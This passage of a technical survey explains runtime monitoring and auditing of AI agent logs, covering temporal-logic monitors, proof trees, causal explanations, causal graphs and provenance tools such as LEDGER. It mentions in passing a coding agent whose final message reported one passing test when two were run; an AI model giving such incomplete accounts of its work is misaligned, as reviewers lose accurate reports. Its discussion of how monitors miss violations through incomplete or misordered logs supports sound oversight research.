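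A weaker rule, which allows for randomness, requires that for every run and every other value of the secret, there is some run with that value and the same output. Finite logs cannot show even a violation of this rule, because a missing matching run may not have happened yet. According to the survey of related work by Achilleos and colleagues, Stucki and colleagues found that many HyperLTL formulas that mix "for all" and "for some" in this way cannot be monitored, and they combined monitoring with analysis of the program's code to handle some of them. Finkbeiner and colleagues showed that deciding whether a HyperLTL formula is monitorable is PSPACE-complete if the formula doesn't mix the two, and undecidable in general.

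CTL formulas can distinguish some agents that hyperproperties cannot. Suppose one agent decides before reading a request whether to delete or archive the record, and another decides after reading it. Both can produce the same two logs, "read, delete" and "read, archive", so every hyperproperty holds for both agents or for neither. A CTL formula can tell them apart because only the second agent can still either delete or archive the record after reading the request.

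### The cost in memory and time

Past-time rules without data are cheap to monitor. In the definitions used here, "once" and "since" look only at earlier events, which gives two simple update rules for position i:

- O φ holds at i if φ held at i−1 or O φ held at i−1
- φ S ψ holds at i if ψ held at i−1, or if both φ and φ S ψ held at i−1

At the first event, both are false. The monitor therefore stores a few bits for each part of the formula and updates them once per event. The memory and the time per event are proportional to the length of the formula and do not depend on the length of the run.

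Rules about data need more memory. A monitor for G ∀r. (delete(r) → O approve(r)) needs at least one bit per possible record. With N possible records there are 2^N possible sets of approved records, and the monitor must distinguish them all, because any two sets differ in some record that may be deleted under one but not the other. This takes at least N bits, so if the number of records has no limit, no finite-state monitor can check the rule. In practice, the monitor can keep a table of approved records and look up each deletion, which usually takes about the same short time however large the table is. A million record numbers of eight bytes each take up 8 megabytes, plus the overhead of the table.

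The stricter rule, which requires a fresh approval for every deletion, also needs less memory. The formula (¬delete(r)) S approve(r) becomes false after r is deleted, so the monitor can remove r from its table and keep only unused approvals. With O approve(r), an approval counts forever, so the table only grows. The deadline rule needs even less memory when it has to match notices to records. If each event contains at most one deletion, the monitor stores at most two records at a time.

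Tables can become large when a rule relates several pieces of data, such as "someone other than the requester approved this deletion". A subformula with k variables may need a row for each combination of their values, which is up to m^k rows if each variable has m values. A thousand people and a thousand records could produce a million rows, one for each pair.

No monitor can always give the earliest possible verdict for first-order formulas. A formula that nothing could satisfy is already violated before the first event, so the monitor would have to decide whether an arbitrary first-order formula is satisfiable, and no algorithm can do this. A practical monitor has to restrict the formulas it accepts or report some violations late.

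Some rules need more memory even without data. One example is "the agent closes the case at some point, having sent exactly as many notices as it made deletions". A finite log can confirm this, but a monitor with a fixed number of states can't, because the difference between the two counts may be arbitrarily large. Aceto and colleagues use a similar counting example to show that their results on "eventually" and "always" apply to finite-state monitors but not to all monitors. Adding a counter solves the problem here, but no amount of memory would let a monitor settle P2 or P3 from a single run.

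## Theory: which observations justify a verdict

When a monitor reports "violated" after ten thousand events, an auditor has to read through all of them, although usually only a handful matter. Researchers have proposed several definitions of which events matter. The definitions agree on simple cases but disagree on others, so anyone storing the evidence for a verdict has to choose one.

P1 (no deletion before an approval) is a convenient test. The ordinary run satisfies it. In a new variant, C, the agent violates it by deleting the record before an approval.

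| Event | What happens in variant C | Label |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | The agent reads a request marked "urgent" | none |
| c2 | It asks for approval | none |
| c3 | It deletes record 17 without waiting | delete |
| c4 | The approval arrives | approve |
| c5 | The agent notifies the customer | notice |

### The shortest deciding prefix

The simplest candidate is the shortest prefix of the run after which the verdict is final. For P1, this is e1 to e4 on the ordinary run and c1 to c3 in variant C. A three-valued monitor produces this prefix with no extra work, because the prefix ends at the event where the verdict stops being inconclusive.

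This prefix shows when the verdict became final, but not why. In variant C, its last event happens to be the offending deletion. But under the deadline rule, which requires a notice within two events of each deletion, the last event can be harmless. For example, if the agent deletes a record at e5 and then makes two database queries, the violation becomes final at the second query. Francalanza and Cini (2020), in *Computer Says No*, point out that an engineer who receives only the verdict and the trace still has to work out which part of a conjunction failed, or at which event an "always" rule broke. The monitor has usually already computed this information and discarded it.

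*Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules* (Brindise and Langbort, 2023) gives each rule a status at every point of an agent's known plan. A rule is "active" while the rest of the plan still matters to it, "satisfied" at the last such point and "inactive" after that. On the ordinary run, P1 would be active before e4, satisfied at e4 and inactive from e5. But a rule that the plan breaks is "violated" at every point, so in variant C, P1 has the same status at c1 and c3. To find the deletion, a user has to query the parts of the formula separately.

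### Proof trees

Francalanza and Cini attach a proof to each verdict. They write t ⊢⁺ φ if the finite beginning t proves that φ is satisfied, and t ⊢⁻ φ if it proves that φ is violated. Every logical operator has rules for both. For example, a proof that either φ or ψ is violated also proves that "φ and ψ" is violated. A proof that φ is violated also proves that "not φ" is satisfied. The rules for temporal operators either settle the formula at the current event or pass it on to the next one. The finished proof is a tree whose leaves state whether an atomic proposition holds at a particular event.

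Their logic has no weak until, but it has an operator R ("release") with which φ W ψ can be written as ψ R (φ ∨ ψ). For P1, their rules then amount to the following:

- P1 is satisfied from event i if i is an approval.
- P1 is satisfied from i if i is not a deletion and P1 is satisfied from i+1.
- P1 is violated from i if i is a deletion and not an approval.
- P1 is violated from i if i is not an approval and P1 is violated from i+1.

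On the ordinary run, e4 is an approval, so P1 is satisfied from e4. Since e3 is not a deletion, P1 is also satisfied from e3, and the same reasoning applies to e2 and then e1. The proof uses four facts: the approval at e4 and the absence of a deletion at e1, e2 and e3. In variant C, c3 is a deletion and not an approval, so P1 is violated from c3. Neither c2 nor c1 is an approval, so P1 is also violated from c2 and c1. This proof also uses four facts: the deletion at c3 and the absence of an approval at c1, c2 and c3.

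In both proofs, three of the four facts are that something did not happen. Events e1 to e3 have no labels, but an auditor who kept only e4 could not show that P1 was satisfied, because an unapproved deletion might have come earlier.

Francalanza and Cini prove that the system is sound, meaning that if a proof exists, the verdict is correct for every continuation of the run. The converse fails, because a verdict can be final before any proof exists. For example, "F notice or F ¬notice" is already certain to hold before the first event, but it can only be proved after that event, using whichever half the event makes true.

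A three-valued monitor immediately reports a violation of F notice together with G ¬notice because the two rules contradict each other, but it may never be possible to prove that either rule is violated. On a run without notices, G ¬notice holds, and no finite prefix can refute F notice. The contradiction justifies the monitor's verdict without any event in the log, so an evidence format that requires at least one event per verdict would have no event to record.

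A monitor can build these proofs as events arrive. It searches for a satisfaction proof and a violation proof at the same time, and distinguishes a search that has run out of events from one that has failed permanently. After e3, both searches for P1 have run out of events, so the monitor keeps them and resumes when e4 arrives. The approval at e4 completes the satisfaction proof, and the violation search fails permanently. Francalanza and Cini prove that each step of the search terminates and that later events never change a verdict. They did not measure the overhead, but they warn that recording every rule used may add too much. For a long "until", they suggest storing only how many times the monitor applied the repeated step.

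### Proofs that another program can check

Monitors use complicated algorithms that may contain errors. A proof tree lets a second, simpler program check each verdict. Lima, Herasimau and colleagues built both a monitor and a checker for metric temporal logic (MTL) in *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic*. MTL attaches a time interval to each temporal operator, as in "a notice within 60 seconds".

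Their monitor is unverified code. The checker goes through the proof tree and confirms that each rule applies to the recorded trace, and the team proved the checker itself correct in Isabelle, a program for writing machine-checked proofs. This was a reasonable precaution, because a student, Yuan, found a flaw in the correctness claim for an earlier algorithm by Basin and colleagues that produced similar proofs for LTL.

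Francalanza and Cini's proof rules go through a run one event at a time, while Lima and colleagues' rules follow the definitions of the operators. For example, their rule for a missed deadline lists all the events in the interval at once and states that none of them is a notice. They argue that this is easier to understand because people think about "until" and "since" in terms of their definitions. Their system is also complete, so every verdict has a proof. This works because they require an upper time limit on every "until", so the monitor can wait until the interval is over before it reports.

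A verdict often has more than one proof. In one of their examples, two proofs of the same violation have six nodes each and a third has nine. The monitor returns one of the smallest, on the grounds that small proofs are easier to read, but the choice among equally small ones is arbitrary. Suppose a rule for variant C requires an earlier event that is both an approval and signed by a manager. None of c1, c2 and c3 is an approval or signed by a manager, so for each event the proof can use either the missing approval or the missing signature. If "earlier" includes the present, as in their definition, there are 2³ = 8 equally small proofs. Two auditors could therefore receive different but equally valid evidence for the same violation.

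Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel extended the approach to rules about data in *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*. For variant B, where the approval is for the wrong record, a proof that the first-order rule is violated needs only one record number, r = 17. The proof consists of the deletion of record 17 at e5 and the absence of an approval for record 17 up to that point. A proof that the rule holds has to cover every record, including those that never appear in the log. Their tool, WhyMon, again has a separate checker generated from Isabelle.

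This kind of checker assumes the trace is correct. In variant B, it would accept a proof that P1 is satisfied, because the trace contains the label "approve" at e4. It protects against errors in the monitor but not in the log or the labelling.

### Counterfactual causes

Another approach is to ask what would have changed the verdict. In the simplest version, A is a cause of B if B would not have happened without A. *Explaining a Counterexample Using Causality* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 2009) uses a well-known story to show why this is too simple. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered it anyway, so by the simple test Suzy's throw was not a cause.

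In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl fix the test by allowing hypothetical changes to other facts. Roughly, A is a cause of B if B depends on A under some such change. Suzy's throw passes because the shattering depends on it if Billy doesn't throw. Their full definition adds conditions that exclude Billy's throw if the model records whose rock hit the bottle. They stress that every causal claim is relative to a particular model.

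Beer and colleagues applied a simplified version to counterexamples from a hardware model checker. They treat each atomic proposition at each event as a separate fact that can be switched between true and false. Given a run that violates a formula, they first cut it off at the shortest prefix that settles the violation. A fact is then a cause if one can switch some set of other facts (possibly none) so that

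1. the formula is still violated, and
2. switching this fact as well removes the violation, making the verdict satisfied or inconclusive.

For P1 in variant C, the prefix is c1 to c3. Switching off the deletion at c3 changes the verdict to inconclusive, so the deletion is a cause. Switching on an approval at c1, c2 or c3 changes the verdict to satisfied, so each missing approval is also a cause. An approval at c3 would arrive together with the deletion, which the formula allows. The absence of a deletion at c1 is not a cause, because adding a deletion can never help satisfy P1. The causes are exactly the four facts in the proof tree.

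The same test works for a satisfied verdict. On the ordinary run, removing the approval at e4 changes the verdict to inconclusive, and adding a deletion at e1, e2 or e3 changes it to violated. The approval at e4 and the absence of a deletion at each of e1, e2 and e3 are again the four facts in the proof.

A smallest proof of a violation can omit some of its causes when the violation has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose that every deletion requires both an approval and a backup, and the agent deletes a record that has neither. A smallest proof contains the deletion and just one of the two missing items. Supplying only one of them would not remove the violation, but once either is supplied, the verdict depends on the other. Both missing items are therefore causes, along with the deletion. The list of causes is more useful to an engineer who wants to fix the agent, because fixing only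 the missing item in the proof would leave the rule broken. An auditor who only has to establish that a violation occurred can use the shorter proof.

A proof can also contain a fact that is not a cause. The proof of "F notice or F ¬notice" uses the label of the first event, but switching that label would not change the verdict.

Cutting the run at the first violation keeps the list of causes short. If the agent in variant C deleted a second record at c4 before any approval, that deletion would not count as a cause. Beer and colleagues think the first failure is usually the most interesting, which makes sense for debugging, but an auditor who has to count every unapproved deletion needs a separate verdict for each.

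Beer and colleagues show that finding the exact set of causes for an LTL formula on a single trace is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Trying every set of switches on a run of 40 events with two propositions would mean checking 2⁸⁰ sets, or about 10²⁴. They therefore use an approximation whose running time grows linearly with the length of the formula and with the length of the trace. In their experiments on real hardware designs, its output matched users' intuitions in all examples. The approximation needs only the formula and the trace, so it could in principle run on an agent's log.

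The difficulty of checking a cause also depends on the definition. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern (2014) report in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* that checking under Halpern and Pearl's original definition is NP-complete if every variable has two values and Σ₂ᴾ-complete, which is probably harder, if variables can have more. Halpern and Pearl later adjusted the definition to address problems Hopkins and Pearl had pointed out, and this made checking D₂ᴾ-complete, which is at least as hard as Σ₂ᴾ.

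### Why the agent did it

In variant C, the proof tree and Beer and colleagues' causes both contain the deletion, but neither shows why the agent made it. Temporal causality, which Coenen and colleagues introduced, is a way to look for that reason in the system's inputs. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues, 2024) generalised the definition and gave the first complete algorithm for computing temporal causes.

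The definition requires a model of the system, an actual run and an effect, such as "P1 is violated". The cause, usually described by a formula, is a set C of input sequences that meets three conditions.

- The actual inputs belong to C, and every run with those inputs has the effect.
- For every input sequence outside C, there is another one outside C that is at least as close to the actual inputs and can produce a run without the effect.
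- No smaller set meets the first two conditions.

One input sequence is at least as close to the actual inputs as another if its differences from them are a subset of the other's. Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that a cause is unique if it exists. They also prove that an input sequence belongs to the cause exactly when every run whose inputs are at least as close as that sequence has the effect.

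To apply this to P1, suppose the agent deletes the record at the third event if the request is marked "urgent", and otherwise waits for an approval before deleting it. The inputs are the urgent mark and the approvals. In variant C, removing the mark or adding an approval at c1, c2 or c3 prevents the violation. Other changes to the inputs make no difference. The cause of the violation is therefore that the request was marked urgent and no approval arrived by c3. The deletion is not part of the cause because it is an output.

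In the ordinary run, P1 is satisfied only because the request was not marked urgent. The approval at e4 is not a cause, because without it this agent would have waited forever, which also satisfies P1. Beer and colleagues' test includes the approval because the test concerns the monitor's final verdict, which would have stayed inconclusive without the approval.

| Definition | P1 satisfied, ordinary run | P1 violated, variant C |
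|---|---|---|
| Shortest deciding prefix | e1 to e4 | c1 to c3 |
| Proof tree | approval at e4, no deletion at e1 to e3 | deletion at c3, no approval at c1 to c3 |
| Counterfactual causes on the trace | the same four facts | the same four facts |
| Temporal cause, for the policy above | request not marked urgent | request marked urgent, no approval at c1 to c3 |

The cause describes what mattered on this run, not everything that could have the same effect. Suppose the agent would also delete a record without approval if someone flagged it as spam. Nobody flagged the record in variant C, so the flag is not part of the cause.

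The first condition is a serious obstacle for language-model agents, because no cause exists if the same inputs could also have led to a run without the violation. Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that a cause is missing only in this situation, but a model that samples its output will often be in it. One could treat the random choices as inputs too, though the cause might then be an uninformative fact about random numbers. The system model is another obstacle, because nobody has an exact model of how a language model responds to every input. Rerunning the agent without the word "urgent" gives some evidence about one alternative, but the definition covers all alternatives.

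Temporal causes are also hard to compute. In *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality*, Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025) show that the automaton describing a cause may be exponential in the size of the system and doubly exponential in the size of the effect. They also prove that if an effect always shows after finitely many events, as a violation of P1 does, its cause can be recognised after finitely many inputs. If the effect is a safety property, so is its cause.

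This fails for some combinations of the two. For example, an agent might send a heartbeat signal at every event, and the effect might be "the heartbeat never stops, or it resumes at some point after a gap". If each heartbeat is a free input, the cause is that heartbeats occur infinitely often, which no finite log can confirm or refute.

A violation of a hyperproperty, such as the rule that a secret must not influence the output, involves at least two runs. Coenen and colleagues (2022) identify the actual causes of such violations, so an engineer does not have to compare the runs by hand.

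These definitions all concern the effect of changing something. The arrows in a graph of an agent's log may mean something weaker, for example that one event used the output of another.

### When the evidence is something missing

Suppose the agent deletes record 17 at e5 and then queries the database at e6 and e7, which breaks the deadline rule. The proof of the violation contains the deletion at e5 and the absence of a notice at e6 and e7. An auditor therefore needs the event that started the deadline, the deadline itself, and a reason to believe that the log between them is complete.

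The proof does not establish that the log is complete. If the agent sent a notice between e5 and e6 and the logging service dropped the entry, the proof is still valid for the recorded trace, and a verified checker will accept it. A missing entry can make it look as if no notice was sent, but it cannot add a deletion to the log. Missing entries also affect P1, since a dropped approval can make a compliant run look like a violation and a dropped deletion can hide a real one.

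Evidence that the log is complete has to come from outside the formula. Consecutive sequence numbers can show that the log has no gaps, provided the system numbers each event before the event can get lost. The mail server's records can show whether it sent a notice that the agent's log omits. A careful checker would record the verdict as "violated, assuming the log is complete from e5 to e7" and link to the evidence for that assumption.

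When a deadline is in clock time, the auditor also has to know that it has passed. If the notice is due within 60 seconds, the last event before the deadline doesn't show that the time is up, because another event could still arrive in time. Lima and colleagues assume that time stamps keep increasing, so their monitors can close the interval when an event arrives with a time stamp after the deadline. If the agent shuts down after the deletion, such an event may never arrive. Recording a clock signal in the log, say once a minute, would solve this problem.

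A full proof grows with the number of events in the interval. If the agent has a day to send the notice and produces 100,000 events in that time without sending it, the proof contains 100,000 statements, one for each event, that the event was not a notice. A single statement that no event in the interval was a notice, together with the log, carries the same information, and a checker can verify it in one pass.

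If a property requires something to happen eventually but sets no deadline, no finite set of observations can show that it failed. Beer and colleagues give the example of F p on a run where p is never true. Each of the infinitely many moments at which p is false is a cause of the failure. The same applies to P2 (a notice follows every deletion) if the notice never comes.

### Witnesses and counterexamples for CTL

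One run is enough to show that a system breaks an LTL formula. A CTL formula concerns the possible continuations, so the evidence may have to include several of them. In *Visualising CTL Witnesses and Counterexamples*, Rensink (2026) works out the smallest evidence for each operator. This evidence is a part of the system's model in which some states are marked as "closed", meaning that the evidence includes every possible next step from them. The full model may contain further steps from the other states, which are called open.

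The table applies Rensink's conditions to the common operators, for a finite model in which every state has a successor.

| Formula | Smallest evidence that it holds | Smallest evidence that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| EX φ | one step to a state where φ holds | every next step, with φ false after each; the first state is closed |
| EF φ | a finite path to a state where φ holds | all reachable states, all closed, with φ false in each |
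| EG φ | a path that ends in a loop, with φ true throughout | branching paths that all reach a state where φ is false; every state before that is closed |
| AG φ | all reachable states, all closed, with φ true in each | a finite path to a state where φ is false |
| AF φ | branching paths that all reach a state where φ holds; every state before that is closed | a path that ends in a loop, with φ false throughout |

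The evidence is a single path when an "on some path" formula with a simple φ holds, or when an "on all paths" formula fails. In the opposite cases, the evidence has to cover every alternative. Rensink proves that evidence of this form is always sufficient. It is necessary only if the parts of the formula can be true or false independently, since a formula that is true in every model needs no evidence.

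Nested formulas can need a tree as a counterexample even when all their quantifiers are "on all paths". The rule "no run ever opens payments, or no run ever opens the database", written AG ¬payments ∨ AG ¬database, fails only if both halves fail, so its counterexample is two paths from the same starting state. The formula AF AG ¬delete also needs a tree when it fails for the agent that can idle forever but could delete something at any moment. That tree is the endless idling path with a branch to a deletion at each step.

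Researchers had studied such tree-like counterexamples for the part of CTL that uses only "on all paths", as Rensink recounts, and others had worked out when a single path is enough. The closed states extend the idea to all of CTL. They compactly record that something is impossible, whereas the older proof graphs for more powerful logics need a separate entry for each missing step.

P3 (restoration remains possible after every deletion) fails in the system without a backup, where the agent deletes the record in s₀ and then idles in s₁. The evidence is the deletion in s₀, the marking of both states as closed, and the absence of a restoration in either. In a larger system, the evidence would be a path to the deletion and every state reachable from there, possibly thousands. If P3 holds, the evidence is every reachable state and, for each deletion, a path from it to a restoration.

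A model checker can produce this evidence with almost no extra work, because the marking algorithm of Clarke and colleagues only has to record the reason for each mark. Reading the evidence is harder. Rensink built an interactive tool that draws the evidence for one part of the formula at a time, but acknowledges that such pictures only help with small models.

A log can supply open states but not closed ones, because it records only the steps the agent took, not the others it could have taken. This is why black-box monitors have the limits described in the previous section. One run can confirm EF φ or refute AG φ because the evidence needed is a finite path of open states. Refuting EF restore requires showing that a state is closed, for example with the database's access rules and the list of existing backups.

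## Formal models of an agent's run as a graph of causes

The formulas and verdicts so far treat a run as a single sequence of events. When an agent calls sub-agents, or several agents work at once, that sequence doesn't show which events each agent had information about when it acted, because an event can come earlier in the log without that information having reached the agent. Some researchers therefore record a run as a graph, with arrows from each event to the later events it may have influenced.

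### An approval that arrives too late

In variant D, a Reviewer agent approves deletions and a Worker agent carries them out. Time runs down the page.

```
     Worker                             Reviewer
 1   w1  asks for approval ──────┐
 2                               └────► r1  receives the request
 3                                      r2  approves deleting record 17
 4                               ┌───── r3  sends the approval
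 5   w2  deletes record 17       │
 6   w3  receives the approval ◄─┘
```

In a log sorted by time, the approval at r2 comes before the deletion at w2, and both concern record 17. The log therefore satisfies P1 (no deletion before an approval) and its first-order version, which detected the wrong record number in variant B. But the Worker deleted the record before it received the Reviewer's answer, and would have deleted it even if the Reviewer had refused.

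Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order that separates the two cases. Event a "happened before" event b if

- the same process (here, the same agent) produced a and then b,
- a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, or
- a chain of such steps leads from a to b.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. In variant D, r2 happened before w3, but r2 and w2 are concurrent because no chain leads from the approval to the deletion. The Rutgers University lecture notes *Logical clocks* warn that time-of-day stamps may put concurrent events in the wrong order. Here the stamps are correct, but the log is still misleading. The organisation probably wants a rule that an approval of the record must happen before its deletion in Lamport's sense, and variant D violates that rule.

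A sorted log can also make an agent look worse than it was. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, gives the example of a Committer agent that merges a code change after a TestRunner agent has reported a pass. A later test has failed, but the report of that failure has not yet reached the Committer. A monitor that reads a log sorted by sending time would find the failure before the merge and block the merge. That is useful if the aim is to stop bad merges and the monitor gets the report in time, but it is a false alarm if the aim is to judge whether the Committer followed its instructions.

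Agents that share a memory have the same problem. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, describes a flight-booking agent that reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a reservation. Meanwhile another agent changes the date to 21 June, and the first agent then books the old date. For each operation, Khan's model records when the agent read its inputs and when it wrote its result, so a checker can detect a change in between. In a pilot with GPT-4o, such stale reads occurred at rates of 1%, 35% and 100% on three workloads. Khan designed the 1% and 100% workloads to produce extreme rates, so the figures don't show how common the problem is in practice. Khan also reproduced a related fault in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, where one write silently overwrote another.

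### One cause per event

Foldvik (2026), in *Causal-Temporal Event Graphs*, proposes a simple graph for agents that call sub-agents. A causal-temporal event graph consists of

- a finite set of events with arrows between them, where one event, the root, has no incoming arrow, every other event has exactly one, and every event is reachable from the root
- a time stamp t(n) for each event n, with t(m) < t(n) whenever an arrow leads from m to n
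- a type for each event, such as "tool call".

The graph is therefore a tree in which every event except the root has one causal parent. An agent can extend the tree in two ways. It can add new events below an existing one, or attach a sub-agent's finished tree below any event that is earlier than that tree's root. Foldvik proves that these steps always produce a valid graph, even if the session crashes halfway, so each agent can keep its own record without a central coordinator. A database needs only one row per event, with a reference to the event's parent.

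Nobody can reliably reconstruct the tree from time stamps afterwards. Suppose an agent runs search A, then search B, and then writes a file. This order fits both a tree in which A led to the file and one in which B did. Foldvik concludes that agents should record the causal links as they work.

In variant D, the tree would reveal the fault, because the path from the root to the deletion (w1, w2) contains no approval. But w3 has two direct predecessors, the Worker's own previous event w2 and the Reviewer's message r3, and the tree can keep only one. If it keeps w2, the delivery of the approval disappears from the graph. If it keeps r3, only the time stamps show that the Worker had already deleted the record. Foldvik leaves direct messages between agents that are not parent and sub-agent to future work.

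A decision based on n observations needs n incoming arrows, but a tree allows only one, so it drops the other n − 1. Suppose a deletion requires both an approval and a confirmed backup, and the two answers arrive on separate branches. If the approval is the deletion's parent, a checker that follows the path back finds no backup confirmation and reports a violation that didn't happen. Placing the backup confirmation above the approval on the same path would avoid this error, but it would falsely show the backup as a cause of the approval.

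Foldvik chose single parents partly because an agent that gets a finished result from a sub-agent can't tell which of the sub-agent's internal events influenced what it does next. That is a fair reason not to guess at arrows into the sub-agent's work, but it doesn't apply to two messages that the agent received itself. A valid graph may also be wrong, because an agent can attach the deletion to an irrelevant event without breaking any of the conditions. A practical compromise is to keep the tree and add extra connections, which OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for tracing software, supports as "links". According to its *Creating links between traces*, links connect operations that are related but may have no direct parent-child relationship, for example when a program handles several requests in one batch.

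### Guards that read the causal past

Bollig's Causal Past Logic lets an agent check, when it makes a decision, what it has had a chance to learn. The logic adapts an older one for distributed programs to ZipperGen, a framework in which a programmer writes one workflow for all the agents and the software derives each agent's part. The formulas are guards, conditions that an agent evaluates to choose a branch or decide whether to repeat a loop.

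The logic describes a run as a message sequence chart, essentially the drawing of variant D, in which each event also carries the values of its agent's variables. An event is visible from an event e if it happened before e or is e itself.

| Formula | Holds at event e of an agent when |
|---|---|
| Y φ (previous) | φ held at the same agent's previous event |
| φ S ψ (since) | ψ held at e or an earlier event of the same agent, and φ has held at each of its events after that, up to and including e |
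| @A(φ) | φ holds at the latest event of agent A that is visible from e |
| P_A(φ) | φ holds at some event of agent A that is visible from e |

If no event of A is visible, @A(φ) and P_A(φ) are false. The term @A.x is the value of the variable x at A's latest visible event, and any comparison that uses it is false if no such event exists. "Since" includes the present here, unlike the version used earlier for P1.

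In the code-review example, the Committer's guard includes these two conditions:

@TestRunner.candidate = candidate

@TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed)

The latest tests the Committer knows about must be for the version it is about to merge, and they must have passed with no later failure visible. The status "pending" marks the start of a new round of tests, so a pass for an old version can't count for a new one. Inside @TestRunner(…), "since" applies to the TestRunner's history, whereas outside it would apply to the Committer's.

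For variant D, suppose the Reviewer keeps a set called "approved" with the numbers of all the records it has approved, and the Worker stores the number of the record it wants to delete in "record". The guard can be

record ∈ @Reviewer.approved

The logic has no way to say "for every record", so the set takes over that job from the first-order version of P1.

The Worker evaluates the guard at a decision event d, just before it would delete the record. Only w1 and d are visible from d, and neither is a Reviewer event, so @Reviewer.approved has no value and the guard is false. If the workflow makes the Worker wait for the approval, r3 becomes visible when it arrives and the guard becomes true. If the Reviewer had approved record 12 instead, as in variant B, @Reviewer.approved would be {12} and the guard would stay false.

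To do this during a run, each agent stores a count of the visible events of every agent, known as a vector clock. It also stores the truth values of all the parts of the guards, and the variables they need, at each agent's latest visible event. At every event it does the following:

1. If the event is the receipt of a message, it compares the counts in the message with its own. Wherever the message has a higher count for some agent, it copies that agent's values from the message.
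2. It adds one to its own count and updates its variables.
3. It evaluates the parts of each guard, smallest first, and updates "since" from its previous value, as the past-time monitors described earlier do.
4. If the event is the sending of a message, it attaches a copy of its counts and stored values.

| Worker's event | Visible events (Worker, Reviewer) | @Reviewer.approved | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
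| w1, asks for approval | 1, 0 | no value | false |
| d, first decision | 2, 0 | no value | false |
| w3, receives the approval | 3, 3 | {17} | true |
| second decision | 4, 3 | {17} | true |

Bollig proved that the value an agent computes in this way always agrees with the formula's definition, and checked the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The result holds even if messages arrive out of order, because an older message can't overwrite newer values.

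Checking the guards adds little overhead compared with calling a language model. The code-review guard, with four agents, took at most 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. With 32 agents and a guard of 16 conditions, the extra data grew to 17 kilobytes per message. Bollig also asked GPT-6 Astra to write workflows with such guards from short descriptions. All six final workflows were correct, but in one run the model first put "since" outside the @ operator and found the mistake only through its own tests.

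A guard shows that a decision fitted the information the agent had received, which may be out of date. If the Reviewer withdraws the approval but the withdrawal message is still in transit, the guard remains true and the Worker deletes the record. To prevent this, the Worker would have to confirm with the Reviewer at the moment of deletion, or the system would have to lock the approval. The guard also depends on every message carrying the counts, so an approval that reached the Worker by ordinary email would not make the guard true.

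### Provenance graphs and the evidence view

A receipt in a message sequence chart can have two direct predecessors, but the arrows don't show the kind of influence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, defines an execution provenance graph that does. The graph is a tuple (V, E, τ, λ, α), where V is the set of nodes, E is the set of edges, τ gives each node a type, λ gives each edge a relation, and α adds attributes such as time stamps. Each node is an evidence unit, which has content (a document, message, tool output or claim); an execution unit, which is something that happened (a tool call or reasoning step); or an actor. A tool call and its output are therefore separate nodes. Two nodes can have several edges between them, and a node can have any number of causes.

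| Relation | Meaning | How one can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A step received this item as input | Log |
| Generate | A step produced this item | Log |
| Update | An item replaced another in the same place | Log if the store keeps versions, otherwise inference |
| Trigger | A step happened because of this | Log if ordinary code started the step, otherwise inference |
| Depend-on | Without this, a step would have had different arguments or behaved differently | Inference, for example from reruns |
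| Derive | One item's content is a transformation of another's, such as a summary | Inference, or the agent's own statement |
| Support | The content of one item justifies a claim or action | Inference, or the agent's own statement |
| Contradict | Two items can't both be true | Inference, or the agent's own statement |
| Invalidate | An item shows that one may no longer rely on another | Inference, or the agent's own statement |

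Time order stays in the time stamps and is deliberately not a relation, so two neighbouring events in a log don't count as connected unless someone has established a connection.

The evidence view is a smaller graph for someone who wants to know what justified a result. It keeps only the edges for support, contradiction, invalidation and derivation. It then adds a "support candidate" edge wherever content could have flowed from a piece of evidence through at least one step into a claim, but nobody has judged whether the evidence supports the claim. In Wang and colleagues' example, the view keeps seven of twenty edges and adds four candidates. One candidate runs from a memory item that later turned out to be wrong to the agent's final answer, so an auditor would want to check it.

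The evidence view can't replace the full graph because different runs can have the same view. The deletions in three variants show why an auditor needs both. "Support" depends on whether the content of the approval justifies deleting record 17, given that such a deletion requires the Reviewer's approval.

| Run | Did the agent use the approval? | Does the approval support the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
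| Ordinary run | yes | yes |
| Variant B (approval for record 12) | yes | no |
| Variant D (approval arrives late) | no | yes |

Support depends only on content, so it holds whether or not the agent read the approval. Variant D would look like a properly approved deletion in the evidence view alone, as would variant B in a log of inputs alone.

### Following a claim back to its evidence

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a working system that runs alongside a coding agent and shows such a graph to human reviewers. The graph has three layers. Trace Records are the captured messages, tool calls and results. Evidence Nodes group related records, such as a command and its output, or represent a file or plot. Workflow Nodes group Evidence Nodes into phases such as "inspect", "validate" and "claim". Evidence Nodes represent actions and objects, not a monitor's verdicts.

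Six types of edge connect the nodes: "frames", "uses", "produces", "informs", "checked_by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from the agent's final claim, follow the "supports" edges back to the files and tests behind it, and open the original records.

Kim and colleagues tried the system on two sessions of the coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5. In one, the agent added a function to the NetworkX software library. After its first version passed the tests, the agent checked how similar functions handle missing nodes, added a fix and ran a second test. The agent's final message reported a single passing run, but the graph separated the two tests and linked each to the behaviour it covered. In the other session, the agent analysed air-quality data. A reviewer could trace the daily pattern it reported back through a plot and tables to a script that had failed once before the agent repaired it.

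These case studies show that the graph can contain useful connections, but they don't measure how often its edges are right or whether it helps reviewers catch more errors. Ordinary code extracts the Trace Records, but a language model groups them and chooses the edges, and Kim and colleagues warn that the model's choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. A "supports" edge therefore only suggests where to look, and the reviewer still has to read the records.

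### Three meanings of "cause"

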